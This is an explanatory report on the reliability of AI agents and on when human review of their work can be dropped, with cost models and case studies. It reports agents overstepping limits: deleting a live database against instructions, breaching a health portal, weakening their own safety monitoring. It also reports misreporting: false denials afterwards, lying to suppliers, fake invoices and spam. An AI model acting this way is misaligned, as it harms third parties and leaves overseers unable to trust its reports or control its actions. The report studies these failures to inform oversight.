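The Princeton study is small. An agent with 80% accuracy fails only about five of the 26 airline tasks, which is very little evidence of whether it can recognise its failures. The models are also old. In late November 2026, the newest on the tracker was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, so it didn't cover Claude Opus 4.8, any Fable model or GPT-6 Astra.

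The researchers used one harness for each benchmark, and a different one might have changed the results considerably, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. They also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, which may have made those agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

Princeton's published results include corrections for several earlier mistakes. An earlier formula gave an outcome consistency of zero to any task with mixed results. On GAIA, agents could also sometimes find the answer in a file on the test computer or in a copy of the benchmark online.

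The choice of metrics also affects the overall average. All 15 agents already score between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, so further gains there can raise the average only slightly. Predictability scores range more widely, from 0.43 to 0.84.

But part of that range reflects accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it scores as more predictable just by succeeding more often. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard has a Brier score of 0.81, almost exactly what it would have got by reporting 100% confidence every time.

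Replacing the Brier score with discrimination changes the ranking a lot. The most accurate agent drops from third place to joint eighth, level with one that succeeds only 27.6% of the time. The gap between the best and worst overall scores also narrows from 0.18 to about 0.11. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy therefore still holds and even looks stronger, but the exact scores depend heavily on how the researchers combined the metrics.

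High robustness scores may also mean that the disturbances were mild. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* found much larger effects when customers spoke to agents over a simulated phone line. Voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clear sound and no interruptions, but 26–38% with realistic noise and interruptions. Language can also matter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1% on 41 airline tasks in English and 85.4% on the same tasks in Japanese.

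As long as agents make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, with one steady and the other erratic. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy.

None of the twelve metrics measures reliability in the traditional engineering sense, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet suit general-purpose agents, because nobody can list everything such an agent will be asked to do or agree on what counts as a failure. This is less of a problem for an employer with one well-defined job, such as processing claims. It can run the agent several times on each of a sample of past claims and count the claims it gets right every time.

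## How much are agents left alone today, and what has happened when they were?

Most people who use agents still supervise them, but they do it differently as they gain experience. The most detailed evidence is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and almost a million tool calls that agents made through its API. The data cover late 2025 and early 2026, so they predate all the current leading models.

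### From approving actions to watching

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic defines a turn as starting when the agent begins working and ending when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

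These two trends are compatible. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, but users who have turned approvals off have to stop the agent when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent by monitoring it and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the interruption rate includes only the problems that users noticed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

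Among agents running through Anthropic's API, people were involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where approving every step is less practical. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person where there wasn't one, so the figures are probably too high. But they leave out any later review by a customer's staff, which Anthropic can't see.

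Only 0.8% of the tool calls, or one in 125, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Many jobs may still contain an irreversible action, because a long job can easily include more than 125 calls. In an expense claim of 493 steps, for example, nearly everything before the final submission can be undone.

Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that the agent doesn't always detect when it lacks information. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but waits for a reply before making consequential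 decisions.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls. Customer service, sales and finance each made up a few per cent at most. Anthropic points out that work in law or finance can be much harder to check than code, so users in those fields may be slower to trust agents. A 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, which Anthropic cites, found that businesses tend to use simple agents supervised by people.

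Use has grown since then. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, running to April 2026, Anthropic found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. They may have been watching the agent for much of that time, so the figure doesn't show how long it worked unsupervised.

### What agents can do alone and what people let them do

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The growth was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects users' increasing trust and ambition.

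Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company infers from this and the steady growth in turn length that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

Anthropic also compares the longest turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, but acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable, since a time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs.

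Users also usually need a much higher success rate than 50%. Under the half-life model, an agent that succeeds at five-hour tasks 50% of the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. The model is unreliable at such high success rates, but the calculation shows why checking on an agent every few minutes isn't necessarily too cautious.

### Project Vend

Running a small shop requires little specialist knowledge, but the work continues for months and customers can try to cheat. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius did.

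In the first phase, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools. The agent could now always see what it had paid for an item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Weekly losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

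One of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before giving a quote. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A company that uses one agent to check another could run into the same problem.

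Claudius remained easy to fool or lead into trouble. Both agents were ready to sign a contract that set a future price for onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When the *Wall Street Journal* ran a similar machine in its newsroom with $1,000 to start, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

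Even in its profitable phase, Project Vend did not run unsupervised. People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and resolved the agents' problems with customers. Claudius also couldn't pay suppliers itself, so it had to go through a person for every purchase.

### Vending-Bench

A simulation lets testers compare many models without risking real stock. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business. Each job is simple, but the agent has to keep track of all of them for a long time. Every model failed badly in some runs. These failures didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so a lack of memory alone didn't explain them.

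In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks its vending machine. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average results from September:

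| Model | Balance after one year | API cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |

All of these models kept the business going and made a profit on average. They are still far from the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, a figure that Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats. Astra's balance is about a quarter of that estimate, which does not come from people playing the game.

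Mathematical skill was again a poor predictor of performance. Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost five points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4 but finished the year with a little over half as much money.

Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a benchmark that simulates running a vending machine business, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the simulation and remembered details from the benchmark's paper. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a test. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. The benchmark does include such problems on purpose, but because the model suspected this, its result is a doubtful guide to how it would run a real shop.

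The final balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had deliberately made the number up. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous supplier's prices were about a fifth lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds.

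GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than any of the agents that did, so a high score didn't require dishonesty. But an owner who checked only the bank balance wouldn't have known which agents were cheating their suppliers.

### Shops and start-ups with real money

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. In San Francisco, a Claude-powered agent called Luna manages a shop that opened with $100,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarizes an SFGate reporter's account of visiting in September, when the balance was down to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The reporter found few customers and little worth buying.

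Luna tracks deliveries and deals with vendors, while people do the physical work and still approve its decisions. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store". Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

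At Andon's café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona, powered by Google's Gemini, started in April with a budget of about $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. By May, the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of the budget left, according to AJC (2026). Much of the spending went on one-off setup costs, so the early losses are weak evidence of whether the café could eventually make money.

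The routine ordering went worse than the setup. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days failed to order bread in time, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon employee suggested that earlier orders had dropped out of Mona's context window.

Forgetting could explain the duplicate orders and the missing bread, but not every mistake. Willison (2026) notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona also bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Willison also criticizes such experiments for wasting outsiders' time.

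The café was still struggling in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

The newest trial took away human help altogether. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses with ideas of their own. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the conditions. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and 77 hours from its launch on 30 November. The agents had to offer easy refunds and couldn't contact strangers to sell to them. All 15 businesses lost money:

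| Model | Sales | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

Astra ranked first without selling anything because it spent the least, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Few human founders would make a profit in their first three days either, so the trial mainly shows how agents behave when they have a company card and are unsupervised. The agents lost between $18 and $503 per business, and none came close to spending all its money.

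An earlier trial with looser rules caused more trouble. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents $300 and an unlocked computer each, and told each to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had no revenue.

One agent, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts and sent them spam. Including the cost of running the models, the trial lost almost $3,200.

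The two trials' models and tasks differed too much to show that Andon's rules caused the different results. But any income counted toward the goal in the earlier trial, and that goal included no instruction to leave strangers alone.

### Customer service

Businesses have used AI in customer service for longer than in most office work, though the best-known examples are older chatbots that mainly answered questions. In early 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

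In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept its AI assistant but began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision more completely. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were increasing. In August the bank cancelled the cuts, apologised, and admitted that it hadn't properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs.

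In both cases, the company's first announcement was more favourable than its later account. Call volume is a poor measure of success because a bot can reduce the number of calls without solving customers' problems, for instance if people give up. Both examples predate current agents and are weak evidence of how well current agents would do.

### Harm during ordinary work

Some failures have damaged data or security systems, which can cost much more than a bad order of napkins.

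In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it still had access to the live database and deleted it. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

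In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Information Age* reported that the government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The incident shows that an agent can affect an organisation that doesn't use it, and that the organisation may not find out for months.

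In October, OpenAI described two further cases, reported by ABC News, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring and damaged the system people relied on to supervise them. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

These four cases have little in common technically, but in two of them an agent also gave a false account of what had happened. Someone who relied on the agent's report would have wrongly concluded that the Replit data was gone or, in the other case, that the monitoring was intact.

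### Why there is no failure rate for ordinary use

OpenAI has tested how often agents do damage while operating a computer. It counts outcomes such as unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access, according to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. Like the side effects in OSWorld 2.0, these can happen even when the agent completes its task. OpenAI published the following rates of bad outcomes, with and without Auto-review, a safeguard that can refuse an agent's proposed action:

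| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

Auto-review prevented about four-fifths of Sol's bad outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's. Astra may make fewer of the obvious mistakes that a reviewer catches, so a safeguard that works well with one model may not work as well with another.

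OpenAI chose the benchmark's tasks to provoke bad behaviour, so Astra's 2.4% failure rate on them doesn't show how often it does damage in ordinary work. If one in 1,000 of an employer's tasks were as risky as these, the same failure rate would mean about 24 bad outcomes per million tasks. If one in ten were as risky, it would mean 2,400. The benchmark doesn't show which figure is closer for a given employer, and neither figure includes bad outcomes on the employer's other tasks.

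OpenAI's choice of tasks could also distort the comparison between models. If it picked tasks because Sol or a similar model had failed them, Sol would look worse than it would on a fresh set of risky tasks, and Astra's improvement would look larger.

OpenAI ran the comparison in a simplified research set-up without the confirmation steps its customers normally get, so the rates are probably higher than in normal use. But the test doesn't count ordinary errors, such as an expense claim with the wrong amount, which may be far more common than data loss.

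Counts of public incidents can't tell us how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks agents attempted or how many failures went unnoticed or unreported. Ten incidents in a month would be far more worrying if agents had done 1,000 tasks than if they had done a billion. The count can also rise just because more people use agents or companies disclose more. To estimate a failure rate for ordinary work, somebody would have to check every result in a random sample of an agent's finished tasks, including those nobody had complained about.

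## How reliable must an agent be before nobody checks its work?

The answer depends mainly on what a mistake costs and what it costs to look for one. For a job that an agent does many times, an employer can calculate the required success rate from five quantities:

- *p*, the agent's chance of getting a task right
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one result
- *d*, the share of wrong results that a reviewer catches
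- *L*, the loss when a wrong result gets through
- *f*, the cost of fixing a wrong result that the reviewer caught

Without a review, mistakes cost (1 − *p*)*L* per task on average. With a review, the employer pays *c* every time, and a wrong result then costs *f* if the reviewer catches it and *L* otherwise. The average cost is

*c* + (1 − *p*)(*df* + (1 − *d*)*L*).

Setting the first cost below the second and rearranging shows that dropping the review pays when

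*p* > 1 − *c* / (*d*(*L* − *f*)).

This assumes that an uncaught mistake is worse than a caught one. It also leaves out the time reviewers waste on correct results that look wrong.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a review costs $2, the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, and fixing one costs $10. The table compares a job where an uncaught mistake costs $50 with one where it costs $10,010.

| | *L* = $50 | *L* = $10,010 |
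|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 1 − 2/(0.8 × 40) | 1 − 2/(0.8 × 10,000) |
| Success rate needed to drop the review | 93.75% | 99.975% |
| Mistakes this allows | 1 in 16 | 1 in 4,000 |

An agent that is right 98% of the time should go unchecked in the first job, where mistakes cost $1.00 per task without a review and $2.36 with one. In the second job, the same agent costs $200.20 per task without a review and $42.20 with one.

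Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar threshold in minutes, for a reviewer who can choose how long to look. If finding a mistake takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and an uncaught one costs 600, checking stops paying once the agent's error rate falls below

5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%.

Above that rate, a better agent makes the work faster but not more accurate. As the agent improves, a reviewer who minimises total time cuts back on checking just enough that the same share of mistakes gets through. This exact result assumes a particular formula for how quickly reviewers find mistakes. Under other formulas, the share changes as the agent improves.

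These thresholds minimise cost and don't guarantee safety. If the reviewer catches only 30% of mistakes, the threshold for the $50 job falls from 93.75% to 83.3%, even though the agent is no safer. A review that catches so few mistakes is worth $2 only if the agent makes mistakes more often.

### Comparing the agent with a person

An employer may instead be choosing between an unchecked agent and an unchecked person. If the person succeeds at rate *q* and costs *h* per task, and the agent costs *a*, the agent is preferable when

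*p* > *q* − (*h* − *a*)/*L*.

Suppose a clerk is right 98% of the time and costs $10 per task, while an agent costs $2. If a mistake costs $50, the agent needs a success rate of only 82% to match the clerk's total cost, because the $8 saved per task covers the extra mistakes. If a mistake costs $10,010, the agent needs 97.92%, almost as high as the clerk's rate.

In the $10,010 job, an agent that matches the clerk's 98% is therefore the better choice, but leaving either one unchecked would be a mistake. The $2 review cuts the total cost per task from $202.20 to $44.20 for the agent and from $210.20 to $52.20 for the clerk. So an agent that matches human accuracy can be worth using and still need someone to check its work.

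The comparison also assumes that an agent's mistake does as much harm as a person's. It may do more harm if the agent repeats it on hundreds of records before anyone notices.

### How often people get routine work wrong

People are very accurate at simple copying. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008. They found that 0.29% of fields were wrong when one person typed in the data, and 0.14% when two people entered the same data independently and resolved any differences. A newer laboratory study, *Comparison of precision of a paperless electronic input method*, found error rates between 0.01% and 0.17%.

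Error rates are much higher when people have to find or work out the information. Garza and colleagues found a pooled error rate of 6.57% for extracting facts from medical records, with wide variation between studies. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that an average of 3.9% of spreadsheet cells contained errors across 14 laboratory studies. At that rate, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 63% chance of being wrong if errors are independent.

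The cost model requires a success rate for whole tasks, which none of these percentages measures. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* shows how much error rates per field and per record can differ. In a tobacco survey in India, staff got an average of 0.7% of fields wrong in the 162-field records on individuals, but 24% of those records contained an error. If the errors had been independent, about 68% of records would have contained one, so the errors must have clustered in some records.

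An agent that gets 99% of fields right would therefore do worse than an ordinary typist, but one that gets 99% of whole records right would do far better than the survey's staff did before their entries were compared with a second person's to find mistakes.

### What reviewers miss

The 80% detection rate in the examples is optimistic for many kinds of work. Panko reports that people catch about 60% of errors when they inspect spreadsheets, and that a single inspector catches 20% to 40% of errors in program code. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

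Some human reviews catch many more errors. *For the record*, a survey of research on automated clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors may have been easier to find because they were common.

After a check catches a mistake, someone still has to correct it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of how US states could review food-benefit payments, treats these as separate steps. If AI flags 80% of errors and staff correct 80% of those, *d* is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

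Better displays don't necessarily help people check an agent's work more accurately. In user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people reading a log of its steps missed small but important errors. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

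### Reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare

The formula treats *d* as fixed, but reviewers may miss a larger share of mistakes as the agent improves. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a classic experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for targets missed 7% of them when 50% of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

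Training doesn't protect against this. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that earlier studies found similar patterns in radiologists and airport security officers.

If reviewers of expense claims behaved the same way, *d* would fall from 0.93 to 0.70. In the $10,010 job, this would barely lower the threshold, from 99.978% to 99.971%, but the share of mistakes that get through would more than quadruple, from 7% to 30%. The size of the effect in an office is uncertain because reading a claim is different from searching an image. However, an agent near that threshold makes one mistake in several thousand tasks, so its mistakes are far rarer than the targets in the experiment.

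One remedy is to plant known mistakes among the real work. Airport scanners already do this by adding fictitious weapons to images of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that adding known targets to a search task helped people find the rare real ones. This mostly helped with targets that resembled the planted ones, so a reviewer who practises on wrong totals may still miss a forged receipt. Planting mistakes also isn't always the best use of money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen each image.

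Even if planted mistakes don't improve reviewers' attention, they let an employer measure *d* instead of guessing it.

A model reviewer doesn't get bored, but it can still check too little if it is told the work is more reliable than it is. Lijo had a model check short briefs written by another model against company filings. When the reviewer's instructions understated the writer's error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when the instructions gave the true rate.

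### Rare, very large losses

The formula needs the average loss, and a few disasters can make up most of that average. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 uncaught mistakes cost $50 and the other one costs $1 million. The average loss is then

0.999 × $50 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 ≈ $1,050,

and the success rate needed to drop the $2 review rises from 93.75% to 99.76%.

An employer could easily miss the million-dollar mistakes, because a sample of 100 past mistakes would have a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the average would then seem to be $50. Records of past losses are therefore weak evidence for setting *L*. It helps to estimate the cost of anything harmful the agent's access would allow it to do, such as deleting a live database, even if it has never happened.

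An agent that performs well on average can still cause a loss large enough to put a company out of business. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method for qualifying agents for business use that can include a limit on severe losses. For example, an employer can cap the probability of a particular disaster or the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The agent must then meet that limit as well as its overall reliability target.

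### Copies that make the same mistake

Copies of one model may all misread the same new form, whereas human clerks make different mistakes. Suppose an agent processes expense claims in batches of 10,000 and gets 99.95% of them right. If its mistakes are independent, each batch contains about five, which cost $250 in total at $50 each. If instead a fault makes it get every claim wrong in one batch out of 2,000 and it makes no mistakes in the rest, the average is still five per batch, but the company loses $500,000 at once.

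Shared mistakes also limit how much a second copy can help as a reviewer. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, estimated how many independent forecasters a group of *N* agents is worth. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the answer is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

Ten copies of a small model had a correlation of about 0.70, so they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Different models had an average correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would be equivalent to 2.2.

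These were small models answering true-or-false-style questions, but the problem doesn't seem to disappear in better models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

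*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These figures overstate how much the models' errors would overlap when checking office work, because a surprising event makes any sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, an employer shouldn't multiply two models' error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong, because their errors may not be independent. A model from another company is probably a better reviewer than a second copy of the same model, and a program that recalculates the total from the receipts is better than either at catching wrong totals.

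### Losses that fall on other people

An employer that counts only its own losses will stop reviewing an agent's work too early. Suppose a wrong payment costs the employer $50 and a supplier another $450. Counting both losses, review is worth paying for until the agent is 99.49% reliable, but the employer saves money by dropping it at 93.75%. The supplier bears most of the resulting losses and has no say in the decision. In a case such as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, the people affected may not know that an agent was involved.

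Making the employer liable reduces this gap. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Liability works only if the injured party discovers the mistake and can afford to pursue a claim, which is doubtful for a $450 loss.

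### Changing the quantities instead of the agent

An employer can often lower the threshold more easily than it can improve the agent.

Making actions reversible reduces *L*. If the office holds each payment for a week and can cancel it, a mistake found in that time costs little more than one caught in review. In the examples, the $2 review never saves more than it costs when *L* is $12.50 or less, however unreliable the agent is. But a person or a program still has to detect the mistake before the week ends.

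A spending limit caps *L*. Capping the loss in the $10,010 job at $500 lowers the threshold from 99.975% to 99.49%. A limit on each payment doesn't stop an agent from making the same wrong payment 1,000 times, so the employer also needs a daily limit on the total spent by all copies of the agent.

Letting the agent ask questions raises *p*. Suppose a question costs $2 and a mistake costs $50. If the agent asks about 5% of claims and its success rate rises from 98% to 99%, the questions cost an average of 10 cents per claim and save 50 cents. This works only if the agent asks about the right claims. For high-stakes steps, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) suggests studying mandatory checkpoints that apply regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. For an expense claim, the natural checkpoint is just before submission.

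Auditing a random 5% of claims cuts the average cost of review from $2 to 10 cents per claim, but with *d* at 80% it directly catches only 4% of mistakes. Audits are mainly useful for detecting changes in the error rate. If an agent handles 1,000 claims a day and starts getting 10% of them wrong, an audit of 50 claims has a 98% chance of catching at least one mistake on the first day. If the error rate rises only to 0.1%, the chance is about 4% a day.

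*Quality control of phenotypic forms data* describes such an audit of human data entry in a diabetes study. Every quarter, a coordinating centre re-entered 5% of each network's forms. If more than 0.5% of the entries on any type of form were wrong, staff had to check every form of that type from the quarter. This happened only 27 times, and the overall error rate was 0.1%. An employer could apply nearly the same rule to an agent's work.

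### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

The cost formula also works for individual tasks. In the $50 job, a $2 review is worth paying for on any claim with more than a 6.25% chance of being wrong, so an employer could check those claims and let the others through. Identifying them is difficult, and the Princeton reliability study found that agents' stated confidence is often a poor guide.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audit questions. On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% with human help, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its answers, but Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% reviewed because its confidence was more useful for finding its mistakes. A 76% target is much too low for most unsupervised work, though, and the result is little help in estimating how much review a 99% target would need.

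Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested models on financial documents and aimed to keep uncaught errors below 1%. When a model gave no confidence rating, a person had to check everything. When it had to cite its sources and rate its confidence, a person had to check 49%, and the error limit held in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the model check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but the limit held in only 16 set-ups and the work took 2.3 times as long as with the plain model. On summaries of real filings, the confidence ratings were almost useless.

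Even before an employer has an agent, it can use past records to help choose which cases to review. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) uses a company's log of past cases to find steps where staff nearly always did the same thing next, and sends the other steps to a person. Its estimates of accuracy per step were off by 3.4 percentage points on average, which is close enough to find the unpredictable steps but far too imprecise to distinguish 99.9% from 99%.

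### How many successes prove the point

An agent that has never failed may not have done enough tasks for a failure to occur. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent tasks without a mistake. In general, after *n* independent successes and no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Tasks needed, with no failures |
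|---|---|
| 93.75% | 47 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 99.975% | about 12,000 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 |

If the agent fails once, showing that it is 99.9% reliable takes about 4,700 tasks instead of 3,000. A good agent can also fail the test by bad luck. One with a true success rate of 99.95%, which fails half as often as the standard allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a mistake.

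These numbers hold only if whoever marks the tasks catches every failure. If the checker catches only 80% of failures, showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,750 results with no failure found. Answer keys can also be wrong. Ahuja found one that marked two models wrong for giving the right answer, while a third model looked perfect because it had made the same error as the key. For similar reasons, METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon.

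Running an agent five times on each of 600 claims tests it on 600 tasks, not 3,000. An agent that always fails on foreign currency could pass every run if none of the claims involved it. Chatrath and colleagues therefore group repeated runs of the same case in their calculations, and also group cases from the same customer or site. They choose the review rule using one set of cases and test it on another. If the rule fails and the employer changes it, the employer needs new cases to test the revised rule.

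Demonstrations to management are much weaker evidence. Of the 72 set-ups that Ahuja tested, 57 got everything right in a single run on one case. Only 32 of those also met a stricter standard of 99% accuracy, the same answer every time, genuine citations and useful confidence ratings. Ahuja set that standard himself, and his documents were mostly cleaner than real ones.

### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

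A company that processes 100 claims per working day needs 30 working days to collect 3,000 results, and nearly six months to collect 12,000. By then, the agent may be running on a different model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Strictly speaking, the company has to restart its count with each new model, because a model with a higher average score may still make mistakes on tasks the old one always got right.

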